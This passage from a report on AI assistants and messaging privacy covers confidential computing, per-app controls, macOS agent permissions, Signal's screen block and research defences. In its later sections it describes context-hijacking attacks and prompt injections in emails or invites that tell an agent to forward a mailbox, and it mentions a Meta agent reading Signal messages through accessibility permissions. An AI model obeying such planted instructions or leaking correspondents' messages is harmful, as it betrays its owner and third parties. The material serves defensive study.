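1. Before Apple puts a version of the server software into use, it adds the software's cryptographic fingerprint to a public log. Anyone can read the log, and Apple can't quietly remove or change an entry.
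2. When a server starts, its security chip takes the fingerprint of the software actually running and signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the fingerprint and the server's encryption key.
3. The phone checks that genuine Apple hardware signed the attestation and that the fingerprint is in the log.
4. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can open it. If not, it doesn't send the request to that server.
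5. The request travels through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.

Apple says the server keeps nothing after returning its answer, though the company may still record the request's approximate size, how long it took and which features it used.

Outside researchers can download Apple's server software, read the source code of some components and run the system in a virtual machine on a Mac. In 2024 Apple offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. But researchers can't physically inspect the servers in its data centres, so they have to trust that the hardware is what Apple says it is. The public log of server software stops Apple from secretly running unlisted software, but somebody has to examine each new version to notice a change for the worse.

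Data can also bypass the sealed servers. In August 2025, Yoav Magid of Lumia Security reported that when people dictated a WhatsApp message to Siri, the text went to Apple's ordinary Siri servers instead of Private Cloud Compute. Apple said this was due to how other companies' apps work with Siri, not to its newer AI system. Even if Apple is right, a person dictating a message cannot tell which system will receive it.

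### Google's and Meta's versions

Google introduced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. NCC Group, a security company that reviewed it for Google, found that under some conditions the timing of a request could reveal who had sent it. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once.

Meta built its version for WhatsApp, where AI features would otherwise need access to messages that Meta has promised not to read. It uses sealed hardware from AMD and Nvidia, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), and is designed to shut out Meta's own administrators. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that auditors from Trail of Bits found several flaws before launch that broke this promise. Meta patched them all. The auditors warn that "every unmeasured input and missing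 validation can become a vulnerability". An unmeasured input is one that the fingerprint doesn't cover, such as a settings file the server loads afterwards. An attacker who changes it can alter how the server behaves without changing the fingerprint, so the phone still approves the server.

Meta paid outsiders to look for flaws in the system, fixed what they found and let them publish the audit, which is more than most AI companies do. But the audit still found several flaws, even though skilled engineers had built the system specifically to keep Meta out.

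Physical attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could be used to spy on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. The attack extracted secret keys from machines with Intel's and AMD's protections, and Intel's keys could be used to forge attestations. Chipmakers generally don't promise protection against people who can open the server. That is reasonable for a bank renting space in someone else's data centre, but users of a messaging app want to keep out the company that has access to the server. dkg makes this point about Meta, arguing that the promises of confidential computing are shaky against such a powerful adversary.

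Even so, this is a large improvement on an ordinary server. To read people's requests, Meta would have to deliberately attack its own machines, and enough employees would know about it that the secret might get out. On an ordinary server, an employee with the right password might only need to run a search. In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz argues that people need this minimum level of technical protection because someone who doesn't feel safe asking an AI about a worrying symptom may not ask at all. A company also can't give a court old conversations if it never had a readable copy.

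Sealed servers don't address whether an assistant should have received a message at all. Meta has announced Side Chat, a feature that will let WhatsApp users ask Meta AI about a conversation without disrupting it. Even if Meta can't read any of the conversation, an AI the other person didn't invite will still process her messages, probably without her knowledge.

### Choosing which apps an assistant may read

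Since October 2026, iPhone owners have been able to choose, in the Siri settings, which apps Siri AI, Search and suggestions may not read. Apple's release notes of October 26 list this setting, Excluded Apps, in iOS 27.2, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026).

Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, welcomed the setting because the EFF had asked for one earlier in the year, even if it meant losing some features. An owner who excludes her messaging app can't ask Siri to read her messages aloud or reply to them, and Onscreen Awareness stops working in that app. When Siri AI came out in September, neither owners nor developers could block Onscreen Awareness, and limiting the rest of Siri's access meant changing a search setting for each app.

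When a user excludes an app from Siri, some features disappear, which the EFF takes as a sign that the setting works. Their absence shows that Siri no longer uses the app's contents in its answers, but other parts of the system might still read them. Researchers could test this by putting a distinctive phrase in an excluded app and looking for traces of it in the phone's search index and in the log of requests sent to Apple's servers.

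The setting is also off by default. The Chinese edition of the same digest, *iOS 27.2 的 Siri AI 排除 App 設定* (2026), notes that iOS 27.2 also let Siri AI read more data, including voicemail, Safari history, photos attached to messages and the names of people invited to calendar events. An owner who installed the update and changed no settings therefore shared more data than before.

Google's Gemini has three controls on Android, and only one of them works app by app. In that one, called Connected Apps, the owner chooses which apps to link, and access is off by default. Signal isn't on the list because it doesn't support this kind of access. But if the owner turns on Device Assistance, Gemini can read her notifications, including those from Signal. The EFF suspects that most people have Device Assistance on, because Gemini needs it even to set a timer. The third control, for screen context,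 also covers every app at once.

| Control | What it limits | App by app? | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded Apps (iOS 27.2) | Siri AI's access to an app's contents and screen | Yes | October 2026 |
| Connected Apps (Gemini) | Gemini's direct links to apps | Yes | October 2026 |
| Device Assistance (Gemini) | Reading notifications, and basic functions such as timers | No | October 2026 |
| Screen context (Gemini) | Reading the screen | No | October 2026 |
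| System & App Protection Override (macOS 27.3 beta) | An outside program's control of other apps | Yes | November 2026 |
| Full Disk Access (macOS 27.3 beta) | An outside program's access to files | The owner can choose folders or apps instead | November 2026 |

An owner who wants Gemini to set timers but not to read her sister's Signal messages can hide message text in Signal's notification settings, but she then has to open the app to see what anyone wrote. Google could remove this problem by separating timers from notifications and letting owners choose whose notifications Gemini may read.

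### Apple's new permissions for agents on the Mac

Apple has started to restrict outside agents too. *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) quotes an October 2, 2026 statement in which the company said that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed people's files, mail and messages without their full understanding. Apple added that this can also compromise "the privacy of the people users are communicating with", a group that few statements by phone or computer makers mention.

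Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, reports that a single switch in macOS 27.2 let a program read and send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any app. A test version that Apple released on November 16 splits the switch in two. Accessibility is for software that helps people with disabilities, and System & App Protection Override is for programs that automate tasks. The owner can give an automation program access to Mail but not Messages. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, the owner can also make the program ask for permission every time. A symbol in the menu bar shows when one program is controlling another. Some testers have complained that they can't hide it, even for window managers they have trusted for years.

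Full Disk Access is now much harder to grant. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the new screens, where the default button lets the owner choose folders. If she clicks "Bypass System Protections" instead, she has to press a red button for each type of data at risk, turn the access on and enter her password. This warning is better than the old one because it names each type of data separately. The password should also make it harder for an agent that controls the mouse to approve its own request.

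Tsai objects that developers can't offer a read-only version, so a program that only needs to look at files can also change them. He also says the permission system was already unreliable, and that some of his customers grant access to a program that then fails to appear in the list. His third criticism is that, at first, a program couldn't tell the Mac which folders it needed. Apple seems to have fixed this in a later test version, which lets apps request particular sensitive folders (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*).

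The most serious gap is that permissions people have already granted stay in force. Meta's Muse read Signal messages on a Mac through accessibility and screenshot permissions given during setup. Under Apple's new rules, a new customer could keep Muse out of Signal by choosing only the apps she wants help with. If someone had set up Muse in September, it would keep its old, unlimited access unless she removed it. Apple presumably wanted to avoid breaking millions of working programs, but it could ask owners once whether they still want each old permission.

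### Signal's decision to block screen capture

Signal acted without waiting for these changes. On November 20, 2026, Whittaker announced that its phone apps would stop built-in assistants from capturing the screen. On iOS 27, Signal blocks all screenshots in the app. On Android, it blocks them when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026) notes that the protection is on by default, so owners only need to update the app.

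This protection also blocks users' own screenshots. Someone who wants to save a friend's directions or keep a record of threats has to turn it off first, which exposes everyone in the chat to the assistant until that person turns it back on. jlund acknowledged that screen readers and magnifiers might not work properly with Signal's earlier block on Microsoft's Recall. People with poor eyesight may therefore have to choose between reading their messages comfortably and keeping them from the assistant.

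Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete. It doesn't stop an agent from reading notifications or getting messages out of files on the device. Signal also couldn't offer the same protection on Macs without damaging the app for ordinary users, and it has no good way to stop outside agents such as Muse from using accessibility settings, which she says have become "a skeleton key".

Signal's help page *Screen Security* confirms that this protection, like the Recall block, covers only the device it runs on. In *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen*, Reuter (2026) gives the example of an encrypted family group that stops being private once Uncle Dieter has his assistant summarise it. Signal's default still helps, because he would have to turn the protection off before his assistant could read the screen.

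Whittaker demands that Apple, Google and Microsoft give developers a simple, documented way to opt their apps out of AI access by every route, including the screen, files and notifications, without seriously impairing the apps. She also demands that the companies explain in technical detail how their agents collect and process data.

### Who should decide what an assistant reads

Whittaker also argues that confidential computing doesn't meet these demands, because it still lets providers decide how much privacy people get. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* similarly argues that people treat an assistant as their own tool, although a company owns it and controls access to the data.

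iOS 27.2 is a good example of what worries her. Apple added voicemail and browsing history to what Siri AI can use, and the sealed servers could have worked perfectly before and after. They protect whatever arrives, but Apple decides what to send. Signal, by contrast, can't widen access to its users' messages on its servers, because the servers never hold the keys.

Apple and Google can reasonably reply that the maker of an operating system has always had this power, since every Signal message appears on a screen and comes from a keyboard that Apple or Google controls. A public log of server software makes the power easier to monitor than before. If developers could shut assistants out, they would be deciding what happens to messages on somebody else's phone. A blind owner might want Siri to read her Signal messages aloud, for example, and Meta could close WhatsApp to Siri and Gemini simply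 to favour its own assistant. On this view, Excluded Apps rightly leaves the choice to the owner.

The reply is a good argument against giving developers an absolute veto, but the phone's owner can turn off Signal's block. Apple and Google could do the same by letting developers set the default and owners override it. To prevent abuse, they could require any app that blocks their assistants to block its own developer's assistant too. They would lose little, since owners could still give their assistants access to everything on the phone. The reply also doesn't address Whittaker's demand for documentation, which would take some of the companies' engineers' time and help everyone who builds a private app. Whittaker says Apple and Google are talking to Signal about better arrangements.

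### Agents that get only what the task needs

Most of these controls decide whether an agent may read an app at all. Researchers have also tried to limit what the agent does with the data once it has access, which would suit owners who want its help with their messages.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasaryan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) splits the agent into two models. The first sees all the owner's data and the request, and selects only what the task requires. It never communicates with outsiders. The second talks to the clinic or restaurant and sees only that selection. If the restaurant asks for the owner's diagnosis, the second model can't reveal it because it never received it.

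The researchers tested the split design against context hijacking, in which the other party invents a situation that makes sharing private data seem appropriate. An ordinary agent using Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld, but a single context-hijacking message cut this to 45%. The split design protected 97% under attack. The models tested are old, but the design doesn't depend on which model talks to the outsider.

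This design makes the agent less flexible. If the clinic has a good reason to ask something unexpected, such as whether the patient is allergic to latex, the second model has to request that information. The design also depends on the first model selecting the right information, and that model still processes everything, including what other people wrote. Running the first model on the phone would at least keep the unselected messages away from the company.

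*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMeL, a defense against hostile instructions like those researchers have hidden in calendar invitations. Suppose the owner asks her agent to send Sam the address in her landlord's latest email. One model sees only this request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends it to Sam. A second model reads the email and returns the address, but can't use any tools. If hidden text in the email tells the agent to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the agent doesn't do it, because the program has no such step and the second model can't add one.

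The hidden text could still cause the second model to return something other than the address, so CaMeL labels every piece of data with its source and permitted recipients, and checks the labels before each action. An owner could set a rule that information from an email goes only to people who were already on it. The agent would then have to ask her before sending the address to Sam. This rule would protect correspondents more than most settings in commercial products, because it keeps information among the people they shared it with.

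On a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. Losing 7 tasks in 100 seems acceptable for an agent with access to someone's mailbox. The guarantee covers only the rules the system enforces. Somebody has to write those rules, and an owner who approves every request defeats them. The guarantee also doesn't cover false information in an email, such as a false address.

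Phone agents that operate the screen are harder to protect this way, because the agent has to plan before it sees what the apps look like. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) handles this by having the model write a plan with branches for everything it might find. On a benchmark of computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of the best models. Owners would notice a loss that large, so the protection isn't ready for the agents that need it most. Attackers could also put misleading buttons on the screen to steer the agent down a branch that the plan allows but the owner didn't intend.

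None of these designs alone would prevent an accidental disclosure, such as sending Nora the whole to-do list. The evidence is better for preventing such mistakes by making the agent consider the recipient first, as Goel and Gurevych did. The approaches could be combined, so that the agent uses its judgement for ordinary errands within limits set by fixed rules.

### Who is protected by each safeguard

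A few settings let correspondents protect themselves. WhatsApp introduced Advanced Chat Privacy in April 2025. When someone turns it on in a conversation, the others can't export the chat or use its messages with WhatsApp's AI features. Meta can enforce this on everyone's phones because it controls the app, but the setting can't stop an outside agent from reading a notification. Disappearing messages, which Signal and WhatsApp offer, are deleted from both phones after a set time. This leaves less history for an agent the recipient installs later, but it doesn't delete what an agent has already copied.

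| Safeguard | Owner | Bystander | Correspondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware mute switch | Protected while it is on | Protected while it is on | Not protected |
| On-device processing | Protected from the company | Protected from the company, not from the owner | Protected from the company, not from the recipient's agent |
| Confidential computing | Largely protected from the company | Largely protected from the company, not from the owner | Largely protected from the company, not from the recipient's agent |
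| Excluded Apps (iOS 27.2) | Protected from Siri AI in the apps she picks | Not protected | Only if the recipient excludes the app |
| Connected Apps (Gemini) | Partly, since notifications and the screen have separate switches | Not protected | Only if the recipient limits all three |
| New Mac permissions (macOS 27.3 beta) | Protected from newly approved programs | Not protected | Only if the recipient limits the program |
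| Signal's screen-capture block | Protected from built-in assistants reading the screen | Not protected | Protected unless the recipient turns it off |
| Advanced Chat Privacy (WhatsApp) | Protected from WhatsApp's own AI in that chat | Not protected | Protected from WhatsApp's own AI, and can turn it on herself |
| Disappearing messages | Old messages only | Not protected | Old messages only, and can turn them on herself |
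| Data-limiting agents (research) | Protected from many disclosures and planted instructions | Only where the agent handles notes about them | Limits where messages go, not whether the agent reads them |
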